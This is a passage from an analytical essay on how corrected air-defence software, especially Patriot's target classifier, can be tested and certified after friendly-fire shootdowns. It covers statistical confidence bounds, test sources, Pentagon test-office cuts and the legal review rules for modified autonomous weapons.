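| 90% | 755,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the engineers are 50 percent confident in the correction before testing, they need almost as many tests as the rule of three requires. If they are 95 percent confident, they need none, because they have already assumed what the tests were meant to show. After a shootdown, even 90 percent confidence would be hard to defend, because PDB-6 did not remove Patriot's misclassification problem.

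Armed forces could also gather evidence in use, starting with a small deployment to limit the harm from an error. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for self-driving cars, with more cars entering service as the record of safe operation grows. In air defence, however, a small deployment would produce little evidence. If one battery in 60 had used a corrected classifier during the month of the 2003 war, it would have made about 33,000 observations. Even with no errors, these would have shown only that the error rate was below about 90 per million.

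### The old record after a change

A weapon that has been in service for years has a long record, and its makers would like to keep using that record as evidence of reliability after a correction. But standard statistical methods treat the changed system as a new one. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, allows past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable.

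A compromise is to state how confident one is that the new version is no worse than the old. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how that confidence affects the amount of testing needed. In one example, an assessor who was 90 percent confident needed 100,000 runs without a failure to support a claim for which the ordinary formula, at 99 percent confidence, required 40,394. An assessor who was certain needed the same number of runs for a stronger claim that would ordinarily take 175,000. The comparison is rough, because their conservative method bounds the average of the error rates an assessor considers possible, while the ordinary formula gives a confidence limit. But even a 10 percent doubt about the change can add more testing than the old version's record saves.

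Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old version's error rate as the starting beliefs about the new one, even when the assessor is sure that the new version is no worse. This is cautious before any tests, but it can produce too much confidence afterwards. The old beliefs include some chance that the system is very bad, and a few thousand clean trials quickly rule that out, so confidence rises fast. In the least favourable case, the new version is only moderately bad, which makes it much more likely to survive the tests than a very bad one.

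An excellent record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that a correction did no harm. If the assessor specifies nothing more, a conservative method must allow for the possibility that the other 5 percent consists of cases in which the old version was excellent and the new one is poor. Each additional success of the old version makes those cases more likely. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that this effect disappears if the assessor can justify the 95 percent whatever the old version's error rate was. With a long enough record of success for the old version, confidence in the new one then rises to 95 percent before anyone has tested it.

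The result therefore depends heavily on the 95 percent figure. Salako and colleagues would base such a figure on how often fixes to similar systems have made them less reliable. Patriot's history is discouraging, since testers found that PDB-6.5 and PDB-7 both performed worse against some threats than earlier versions. The calculations also assume that the old version had no failures, but a weapon that needs correcting after a shootdown has had at least one.

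Evidence from earlier testing can count for much less when conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that had driven safely through the winter and would now drive in the same city in summer. In their example, an assessor who was 90 percent confident that summer was no more dangerous could count 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure as about 120 summer ones. They leave changes to the software itself for future work.

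### When a correction stays confined

Engineers can keep much more of the old version's record if they know which cases the correction can affect. Suppose a new rule changes the system's behaviour only for aircraft that give no IFF reply and descend at certain angles, and such cases make up 0.1 percent of all observations. In all other cases, the new version does exactly what the old one did, so its errors there cannot have become more frequent.

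Testers can then concentrate on the 0.1 percent. If they run 3,000 trials drawn from those situations and find no errors, the error rate there is below about 1 in 1,000. Since those situations make up only 1 in 1,000 observations, they add at most about one error per million observations overall. Reaching the same figure takes 30,000 trials for a correction that affects 1 percent of cases and three million for one that may act anywhere.

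The overall bound also includes errors in the part that did not change. With two errors in two million observations, the old system's error rate is below about 3.1 per million with 95 percent confidence. Adding one per million for the corrected situations gives about 4.1. Each figure has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so the confidence in their sum is only about 90 percent. Still, 3,000 trials are enough to show that the correction has not made the system much worse.

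The rule of three does not give a reliable upper bound on the error rate outside the corrected situations. If both shootdowns fell within those situations, the rest of the record contains two million observations without an error, and the rule would put the error rate there below 1.5 per million. But the engineers chose the situations because the shootdowns happened in them, so they would have found no errors in the rest of the record wherever the shootdowns had occurred.

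A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a system has 1,000 separate faults, each of which causes an error once in a billion observations. Together they cause one error per million. In a war with two million observations, two errors occur, almost certainly from different faults, and engineers correct both faults perfectly. The other 998 remain, so the error rate has fallen by only 0.2 percent. If one common fault had caused both errors, correcting it would have removed nearly all of the danger. The losses of the Tornado and the F/A-18 seem to have had different technical causes, which is less encouraging than if they had shared one. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

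Corrections to both hand-written software and neural networks may be confined. A single readable condition may be, and so may a neural network repair that acts only inside a stated box of inputs. If the correction is a guard that can only block launches, testers can concentrate on missed missiles. Retraining may change the label of any track, and so may a large hand-written release such as PDB-6, whose changes can interfere with one another. In principle, developers have to start again with three million trials after either one.

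People can honestly but wrongly claim that a correction's effects are confined, as with the clock routine behind the failure at Dhahran. Engineers have to trace every later calculation that uses a result altered by a hand-written change. When they patch a network, they have to check its behavior at the edge of the patched region as well as inside it.

Changing one component can also make another less effective. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) describes a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate safety monitor that watched for obstacles and could apply the brakes. The researchers replayed the network's crashes with the monitor switched on and measured the share it prevented. As the network learned to drive better, that share sometimes fell, because the remaining crashes were of kinds the monitor handled badly. A round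 of training could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the network's own driving safer.

The same could happen with a guard on a weapon. Suppose the weapon's classifier would cause 100 wrong launches in a long test, and the guard blocks 95 of them. After retraining, the classifier would cause only 20 in the same test, but the guard blocks just 12. The classifier is better, but eight wrong launches now get through instead of five. The guard has not changed, but the earlier evidence that it blocks 95 percent no longer holds. Testers therefore need to test the whole weapon again, not only the part that changed.

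### Running both versions on the same tracks

Engineers can find where a retrained classifier's behaviour changed by running the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks and comparing the labels. They then need to identify the objects only where the labels differ, because the new version has not introduced an error where they match.

How much work this saves depends on how often the two versions disagree. At the 10.4 percent that Yan and colleagues measured between two image networks, three million tracks would produce 312,000 disagreements, far too many for analysts to investigate one by one. At 0.1 percent, there would be 3,000. Two versions of a track classifier might disagree less often than the image networks did, because they would choose among far fewer than the networks' 1,000 labels, but nobody has published a figure. Training methods that keep the new version close to the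 old one, such as focal distillation, therefore also reduce the work of checking.

If analysts examine all 3,000 disagreements and find none that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, retraining has added at most about one error per million tracks like these. The arithmetic is the same as for a confined correction, except that the engineers found the affected cases by comparing the two versions instead of setting them in advance. They still need to record three million tracks, but analysts have to label only the 3,000 on which the versions disagree.

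Sampling the disagreements is of limited help. If the versions disagree on 10 percent of the tracks and analysts check 3,000 of the disagreements at random without finding a new error, the bound on new errors is 10 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 100 per million tracks. A better way to reduce the work is to set aside disagreements that could not affect a launch. If one version labels an object a helicopter and the other an aeroplane, and the crew may fire at neither, analysts can leave the case for later.

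Comparing the old and new versions cannot reveal errors that both make. If both label a certain kind of friendly aircraft a missile, they agree, and nobody looks at the track. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one, but it cannot show that either is good enough. Engineers have to test separately whether the correction works on cases like the original failure.

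The objects can also be hard to identify, because a launch removes some of the evidence. An observer can often tell a landing aircraft from a missile by what it does next, but the interceptor destroyed the Tornado before it could land. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem in cars. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, that does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model.

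Salako and Muhammad also found that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. An air defence log should therefore distinguish aircraft misclassified as missiles from missiles misclassified as aircraft, and record which software version was running.

Developers of AI agents have begun to use similar comparisons before they adopt an update. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes tests of whether a changed agent is no worse than its predecessor on several protected abilities. It cautions that passing these tests does not rule out every kind of failure. For a weapon, the protected abilities would include sparing friendly aircraft and recognising real missiles.

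### How the assumptions fail

All these figures are calculated for independent trials, but radar observations are not independent. Several batteries may follow the same aircraft, and one battery observes it many times. If the aircraft's transponder is broken, all of those observations carry the same risk of error. Suppose observations come in groups of 50 that are all handled correctly or all handled wrongly. Three million observations then contain only 60,000 independent trials, and the bound on the error rate rises from one per million to 50 per million.

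The reports of a missile from two batteries before the loss of the F/A-18 may not have been independent, if interference between their radars misled both. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, offer a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation. An assessor who honestly includes such doubts gets a more cautious answer from the same data, and so usually needs more testing.

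The trials also have to represent the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. Three million clean tracks from peacetime exercises are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in a war in which the enemy jams radars, flies new missiles and sends decoys. Engineers can reasonably believe that the new conditions are no harder and still be wrong. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5.

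Repeated use of the same test set causes a less obvious failure. Suppose a classifier makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 cases in the corrected situations, which is too many. It has a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases by luck. If it fails, the engineers retrain it and repeat the same test. If they test 20 versions that are equally bad but make errors on different cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. They then field that version with a test result that seems to justify 95 percent confidence.

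Reusing the same test data after a correction is a worse problem if engineers have added the tracks that the classifier got wrong to its training data. The next version may pass because it has learned those particular tracks, and the test then shows almost nothing about how it handles others. Programmers who patch written code can make the same mistake by adding an exception for each case that failed. In the process that Butler and Finelli describe, testers give each repaired program a new sequence of inputs, which avoids the problem but uses up data quickly.

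A separate team could make the test cases last longer by keeping them secret and telling the engineers only whether each version passed. If the teams agree in advance on a maximum of 20 attempts, each attempt can have only a 0.25 percent chance of passing a bad classifier, to keep the total risk at 5 percent. That requires about 6,000 error-free cases, only twice the 3,000 needed for a single attempt. But the calculation no longer holds once someone tells the engineers which tracks the classifier got wrong, and after a shootdown they will badly want to know.

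## Test evidence that can be gathered without combat

To test a corrected weapon on millions of tracks, testers can replay recordings of past wars, simulate new cases, fire at targets on a range or watch ordinary air traffic. Each of these sources leaves out something that mattered in 2003.

### Replaying recorded combat

In a replay, engineers feed measurements from an earlier war into the new software and compare its labels with what the objects turned out to be. This is the most direct way to check a known failure, and recordings contain things that nobody would have thought to simulate. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter in the fiscal year 2025 report of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), says that the US Missile Defense Agency extensively analyzed how its systems had performed in real attacks. The office calls this work "highly valuable" for improving software and for deciding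 what to add to later tests.

However, a recording can't show the results of actions that only the new software would have taken. Patriot's computer controls where the radar looks next and when to send an IFF query to a tracked aircraft. If the new version would have sent a second query three seconds after the first, but the old version did not, the recording can't show whether the aircraft would have answered.

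In the 1991 failure at Dhahran, the computer discarded every radar echo outside its misplaced range gate. A recorder that saved only the remaining echoes would have held no trace of the Scud, so even corrected software would miss the missile on replay. Recorders have to capture the echoes before the software filters them.

Testers also need access to the recordings. Patriot has been defending Ukraine against Russian attacks, but DOT&E does not have the US Army's data on how it performed there. Even simple records have been hard to get. In both 2013 and 2017, DOT&E was asking the Army to collect data on how often Patriot systems broke down in the field.

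### Simulation

A simulator calculates what a radar would receive from an object of a given shape, speed and path. Engineers can run thousands of cases, changing one thing at a time, and can include cases too dangerous to fly, such as a jet with a dead transponder approaching a battery that is ready to fire. But a simulator contains only the effects its programmers knew about. If they did not know that Patriot radars can interfere with each other, the simulation would not produce the false tracks that this interference can cause.

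Testers therefore compare simulations with physical measurements, and the two sometimes differ. In 2016 DOT&E reported that a model of titanium fragments from Patriot's newest interceptor striking a warhead was off by more than 10 percent in predicting the speed needed to set off the explosive. The Army used the measurements to correct the model.

Before officials rely on a simulation in an operational test, someone has to accredit it, which means formally accepting it as good enough for a stated purpose. In June 2020 the Army used a program called the Battalion Simulation to represent Patriot in a missile defence test. DOT&E reported that the operational testers judged the program too immature for assessing performance and counted the event only as a developmental test. Five years later, DOT&E reported that tests of the whole missile defence system still lacked an accredited Patriot model,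 among other things. The Missile Defense Agency had also stopped funding a detailed digital simulation of that system in 2024.

Patriot's new radar has a similar gap. Army testers tested three prototypes between July and December 2024, but DOT&E decided that the simulations' accreditation was not valid for this test. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* says the test therefore gave no insight into how well the radar works against ballistic missiles or survives anti-radiation missiles.

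### Real equipment and simulated targets

Testers can also feed simulated targets into a real battery to test its computers and the soldiers operating it. This method, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, can present far more targets than a test range could launch.

Ground tests with mostly simulated targets can find faults that flight tests miss. In fiscal year 2016, Patriot interceptors hit all nine of their targets in flight tests. But in ground tests of the same software release, PDB-8, DOT&E found that Patriot did not always detect or classify targets properly. It also sometimes chose the wrong interceptor, such as an older PAC-2 against a fast ballistic missile.

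A simulation used to test a correction has to include whatever failed. The missing IFF reply was central to the Tornado's misclassification, so a simulator that models IFF poorly could not properly test a correction for that failure. In 2006 DOT&E recommended upgrading Patriot's simulators to model IFF and jamming, according to *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. It was still asking for this after the PDB-6.5 operational test, which ended in 2010. By 2023 the Army had an accredited set of tools that fed simulated combat scenes into live batteries, which should make such tests more realistic.

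### The update that failed in February 2020

In February 2020 a Patriot battery in New Mexico fired two interceptors at a short-range ballistic missile target, using tracking data from another missile defence system, THAAD. Both missed because their seekers never began searching for the target in the last part of the flight. DOT&E traced the failure to an error in the missiles' software update process, which the Army was using for the first time. Laboratory runs before the flight had not revealed the error because they used a different update process.

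The Army corrected the process and changed its preflight ground tests to catch similar errors. In October 2020 it repeated this kind of engagement, and Patriot hit the target.

The same mistake is possible with a retrained network. Engineers may convert the network to a more compact form, for example by rounding its weights, so that it runs on the weapon's computer. If the laboratory tests only the original, nobody has tested the version that crews will use. As a simple check, engineers can install the converted network on a battery by the normal procedure, run a few thousand recorded tracks through it and compare its labels with the laboratory's.

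### The missing anti-radiation missile

Patriot mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Engineers who tighten the criteria for that label need to know that Patriot will still recognise the real thing, and the Army's test plan required a flight test against a realistic target. It has been trying to arrange one for about two decades:

| Fiscal year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2006 | The Army obtained a suitable target through the Navy, but it went to a higher-priority project |
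| 2007 | The Army scheduled the test for December 2007 |
| 2008 | Both targets failed shortly after launch |
| 2013 and 2014 | DOT&E asked for the test again |
| 2016 | The Army postponed the test to 2021 because no target was available |
| 2017 | DOT&E asked for the test again |
| 2018 to 2020 | DOT&E's Patriot entries no longer mentioned it |
| 2025 | DOT&E's list of missile defence tests included no such target |

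There appears to be no public record of the Army flying the test since. The pandemic delayed the next round of Patriot testing, and the operational test due in 2021 slipped to 2022. *Air Defenders test newest Patriot Missile upgrades* (2022), an Army announcement republished by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, describes a year-long test that began in June 2022 but does not mention an anti-radiation target. The Army may have flown one and kept the result classified.

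The December 2007 test failure was especially unfortunate because the test was meant to verify improvements to Patriot's classification algorithm, according to *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. The test is the closest thing in the public record to a live check of the correction the RAF board wanted.

In a separate event that year, a battery tracked a realistic anti-radiation target without firing at it, but an operator classified the target by hand. The event therefore showed that the radar could follow such a missile, though it is poor evidence that the computer could classify one. The operators also made procedural errors during the event. The Army corrected these and planned to check the corrections in the test where both targets failed.

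DOT&E wanted the test mainly to validate simulations. If engineers could record a real missile diving at a battery and show that the simulator produced nearly the same measurements, they would have better reason to trust thousands of simulated dives at other angles. One successful flight would prove little by itself, since it would cover only one type of missile on one approach and would be far too small a sample to give a useful error rate.

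### What flight tests leave out

Flight tests are the only tests here that cover everything from the radar to the collision, but they are expensive and easily spoiled. In October 2019, a target for a Patriot tracking test flew off course, and safety staff destroyed it before the THAAD radar had picked it up.

The crew in a test usually has a good idea of what is coming. DOT&E asked the Army in 2013 to launch targets unannounced within long time windows, and was still asking in 2017. A crew that expects one ballistic missile at a known time doesn't have to work out whether an unexpected symbol is real, as both crews had to in 2003.

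The Army sometimes leaves the difficult part out of a test. Its plan for a 2016 flight called for a manoeuvring aircraft that used jamming, but the aircraft flew without jamming, and the Army postponed that part of the test. In June 2025 Patriot shot down a manoeuvring target with jamming equipment, so at least that gap in testing seems to have closed.

These tests mainly count hits on targets that Patriot is supposed to hit. A system that fired at everything it detected would pass them, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a correction has made friendly aircraft safer.

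### Joint exercises

Exercises with other services and allies can provide many friendly aircraft whose identities are known. These exercises also put several kinds of radar in the same area, as was the case in Iraq in 2003. DOT&E first recommended testing Patriot in such exercises in fiscal year 2005 and still listed the recommendation as open in 2017.

The organisers could recreate the Tornado's circumstances by telling one pilot in 20 to switch off the transponder, leaving the Mode 1 codes out of one battery, and cutting that battery's link to headquarters. They would not tell the crews which aircraft or batteries had the faults, and the launchers would hold no live missiles. The exercise would test the correction together with the people using it, which neither a replay nor a simulation of the software can do.

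Crews in exercises know that no real missile is coming, so they may hold fire more readily than they would under attack. Testers can partly compensate by feeding simulated missiles into the batteries while real aircraft fly overhead. The Army planned to do this with two batteries in the PDB-6.5 operational test, according to *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. It now has trouble finding the aircraft because it has no fighters of its own for testing how well its air defences track and identify targets. The Army has to borrow them from the other services, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

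Exercises also need crews like those who will fight. In fiscal year 2014, DOT&E reported that Patriot's training was inadequate, that there was no money to fix it, and that management had decided to accept the resulting risk to the operational test. Exercises should also include unexpected events, because the errors Hawley described tended to appear when tests departed from the script.

### Running the new version silently

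Engineers can install a new version beside the old one and let both process the same live radar data. The old version controls the weapon, while the new one records the labels it would have given without showing them to the crew. Self-driving car developers call this shadow mode. It uses up no targets, puts nobody at extra risk and tests the new version on real, unplanned faults, such as transponder failures.

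Observing routine air traffic can also produce a lot of data. If 60 batteries each observed 200 aircraft a day, they would collect three million observations in 250 days. Many would be repeated sightings of the same airliners on the same routes, so they would provide less evidence than three million independent trials. But they would include weather, equipment faults and radar interference that no simulator had modeled.

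In peacetime, almost none of the objects a system detects would be missiles. Silent running can therefore show that a new version rarely mistakes ordinary aircraft for missiles, but not that it still recognises missiles, because a version that labelled everything an aircraft would pass the same test. Evidence about missiles has to come from simulators, test ranges or old recordings.

Silent running also has the same limitation as replay, because the old version still controls where the radar points. Since the crew never sees the new labels, the trial cannot test how people would react to them.

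### What is harder for learned models

All these sources can also mislead engineers about hand-written code, but three problems are worse for a learned classifier. The first comes from differences between simulated and real data.

Suppose engineers have 10,000 recorded aircraft tracks but no recordings of real anti-radiation missiles, so they simulate 10,000 missile tracks. In the recordings, radar noise makes each aircraft's measured speed jump by about 5 metres a second from one reading to the next. The simulator adds jumps of only 1 metre a second. A network can separate the two groups almost perfectly by the size of the jumps, without learning anything about how missiles fly.

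If the engineers test the network on tracks held back from the same collection, it will score close to 100 percent. But when a real missile arrives and its measured speed jumps by 5 metres a second, as the recorded aircraft's did, the network will label the missile an aircraft.

The jumps would not affect a written rule that uses only speed, angle and IFF. Engineers might still set the wrong limits if the simulated missiles dived too steeply, but someone could read the limits and question them. With a network, engineers have to guess what it may have learned. They could simulate some aircraft as well and check whether the network classifies them as missiles. They could also simulate a flight they have recorded and compare the network's labels for the two versions. Adding more realistic noise would remove the clue that the jumps provide, but not clues that engineers have failed to notice.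 Even one recording of a real missile would be valuable, so the missing flight test is a bigger problem for a learned classifier than for Patriot's written criteria.

The latest American test reports show that much of the comparison between simulations and reality has yet to be done. Besides the Patriot model and the new radar's invalid accreditation, DOT&E lists unvalidated models of the debris left after an interceptor hits its target. A classifier trained on unrealistic debris could learn to reject it by features that real debris does not have. DOT&E's public chapters don't give a measured error for any of these simulations, so outsiders cannot tell how large the errors are.

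Enemies also change their weapons and tactics. DOT&E has warned since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than American testers can build targets and models of them. It recommends "parametric" targets, whose properties testers can vary to explore a range of possible threats quickly, though these help only with variations that somebody thought to include. An enemy who knows a written rule can exploit it by flying just outside its limits. An enemy facing a neural network may find an odd combination of measurements that it mislabels, and the defenders may not know about the weakness.

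The third problem is that a failure used for retraining is no longer a fair test, and engineers can spoil a test this way by accident. The Tornado's approach might have produced 200 radar measurements. If engineers randomly assign 160 to training and 40 to testing, each test measurement will have near copies in the training set, so the network can get all 40 right and still fail on the next Tornado. Engineers should instead reserve whole flights for testing.

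### The Pentagon's test office

DOT&E approves test plans for major American weapons and judges the results independently of the officials who buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to its staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to GAO figures quoted in a letter from two members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173.

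The remaining staff told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and the Pentagon says they will save money. The programme list is shorter partly because DOT&E merged several entries and dropped programmes that no longer met its criteria.

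The office's latest annual report, from March 2026, rated 16 of 26 tests as adequate, six as partly adequate and four as inadequate, which is similar to the previous nine years. But the report covers the year to September 2025, and the cuts came in the last few months of that year, so it is too early to judge their effect from these figures.

DOT&E observed only five of the 22 missile defence test events it listed for that year, and it did not observe Patriot's flight test in June 2025. The cuts cannot fully explain this, since 11 of the 17 unobserved events took place by the end of May. Still, having fewer staff will make it harder for the office to attend more tests.

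Congress asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due 60 days after a 2026 spending law took effect. DOT&E had not delivered it by May 2026, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). By the end of July, DOT&E had also removed its public annual reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The public accounts of the 2020 update failure and the missing anti-radiation target come from those annual reports, and copies of some survive elsewhere.

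Testing weapons that use learned models will probably require more from DOT&E. The office says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in data analysis and software integration, and it plans to study where recent cuts have left gaps. Someone also has to check whether test data has leaked into the training data and whether a simulator resembles the real world, and a contractor has an interest in finding no problems.

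### What combat proves

Combat tests a weapon and its crew under real pressure, against a real enemy rather than a stand-in on a test range. It can prove that something is possible. DOT&E reported that Patriot "showed some capability" against a mass attack when Iran fired a salvo of missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025.

Combat provides much weaker evidence about how often a weapon fails. Nobody controls the conditions, and if a battery encounters only missiles, its record doesn't show whether it would shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake. A crew may also save an aircraft by ignoring a wrong label, and if nobody logs the error, the software looks more reliable than it is.

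Armed forces also have reasons not to publish failures. POGO, a group that often criticises Pentagon spending, published *Exquisite defense fails in practice*, which uses open sources to assess American air defences in the 2026 war with Iran and acknowledges gaps in what the public knows. Outside estimates of success can easily be wrong when the owner of the radar data does not release it.

A combat record also applies only to the software version used in combat. The Missile Defense Agency has been changing THAAD's software in response to real attacks, and DOT&E wants those updates to undergo their own operational testing.

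## Rules on testing and legal review after a change

DOT&E can ask the Missile Defense Agency to retest updated software, but some corrections also fall under formal rules. These rules determine whether a correction counts as a change that requires testing or approval before crews use the weapon. Most of them were written when changing a weapon's software meant writing new code, and it is often unclear how they apply to a retrained neural network, which has new weights but the same code.

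### The American directive

The main U.S. rules are in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot fits that definition in automatic mode. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

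The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but the Pentagon may since have replaced parts of the 2023 version.

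The 2023 text requires "appropriate" testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational test, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. DOT&E directs the testing, and testers should use automated tools whenever feasible. The requirement amounts to regression testing, although the directive's section on testing uses neither that term nor "machine learning".

Testers must also look for new operating states. An operating state is the system's status, such as automatic mode with the launchers on standby. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require another operational test of the whole weapon.

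These terms suit hand-written control software better than classifiers. Weapon Safe, the feature that makes Patriot wait for an operator's consent even when its launchers are ready, added a new state and new ways of moving between states, so the 2023 text could have required a test of the whole system. Retraining a classifier on more aircraft tracks might add neither, because the modes, the set of labels and the commands would stay the same, even though the label given to a particular track might change. Read literally, the directive could therefore require more testing for a feature that only blocks launches than for a change that could cause them.

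DOT&E has enough discretion to avoid that result. The directive also requires testers to identify "other relevant changes" and requires monitoring to find out when a new design needs more testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to target, such as a friendly jet.

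But the directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient confidence. It calls for the risk of unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes the Pentagon's head of research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. Two testers could both say they had followed the directive even if one required three million tracks without an error and the other only 3,000.

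It is also unclear what counts as a critical safety feature. The command that aborts an interceptor in flight surely counts, and the ability to tell a Tornado from a missile probably should. The ability to recognise a real missile seems more like a matter of ordinary performance. If retraining made a classifier miss one missile in five, a test confined to safety features might not reveal it.

The directive sets stricter requirements for speed. Testers have to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must also verify before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". Project Maven's rapid updates suggest that a neural network could easily pass such a test. A more useful test would be to have the developers correct a known fault and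 then count the negative flips in the corrected version.

The 2023 revision did add a requirement that would help with corrections. The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources used. Scharre (2023) connects this addition with the spread of deep learning since 2012. Engineers may not be able to get a readable explanation of a network's output, but they can still audit its training data. If they know which aircraft tracks the network learned from, they can check whether any resembled the one it got wrong.

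### Approval by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the earlier approval does not cover it.

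Whether a retrained network has a substantially different algorithm depends on what "algorithm" means. Retraining changes only the numbers used in the network's calculations, so the algorithm stays the same if the word refers to the network's design and sequence of calculations. But if it refers to how the weapon turns measurements into labels, retraining may change it a great deal, as Yan and colleagues' comparison of two image networks showed. The second meaning is better for rules on testing and legal review because the labels determine whether a weapon fires at the wrong object.

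The directive does not specify which of the two meanings applies, though a working group can advise on whether a given weapon needs review. Since the test depends on the scope of the officials' earlier approval, they could also prevent the dispute by stating in that approval which kinds of retraining it covers.

Patriot might be exempt from senior review. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts weapons that operators supervise and that defend occupied installations against time-critical or saturation attacks by "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. Defence against ballistic missiles fits this description closely, but a battery that may also fire at crewed aircraft is a harder case. If the exemption applied, the Army would handle a retrained Patriot classifier under its ordinary rules for buying weapons. It would have to document why the exemption applied and would still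 have to meet the testing requirements.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing. After a wartime shootdown, commanders would have an obvious reason to request a waiver, and the public might never know whether they got it. The Pentagon says little about which weapons have been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

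A weapon can also change category without any change to its software, so a reviewer who looked only for new software versions would miss the change. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how crews use them. If a commander lifts the restriction, the weapon can choose its own targets. The directive covers this case by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

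### Proposals from Congress

Within a week of the presidential order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid rewrite of the rules could put American and allied forces at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if the new rules sped up fielding or shortened testing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

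The most useful part of the draft for correcting classifiers is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The battery that held its fire at the second F/A-18 in 2003 could have reported the wrong label to it. The draft would also require weapons to record target selection "data and logic". A neural network can easily record the measurements it received and the scores it produced, but it has no readable logic to record, so its developers would probably have to store the exact version of the weights and rerun the case.

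### Article 36 and the meaning of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, separately requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its own directive requires legal reviews when the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

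A legal review considers, among other things, whether a weapon is indiscriminate, meaning that it cannot be directed at a specific military target. For a learned classifier, that depends on how it performs. A lawyer who approves a classifier because it almost never mistakes an airliner for a missile is relying on measurements of one set of weights.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. The guide counts an existing weapon as new if a modification alters its function, or if it has been modified since passing a review. The second criterion sets no minimum size for the modification, so it could cover every round of retraining. On that reading, Project Maven's six versions in eight days would have needed six reviews if the software had been part of a weapon, and at that pace lawyers would soon be approving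 versions without examining them.

A rule that requires new testing or legal review only when a weapon's function changes can miss dangerous errors. A retrained classifier that still sorts radar tracks into the same categories has the same function, even if it has begun to misclassify airliners as missiles.

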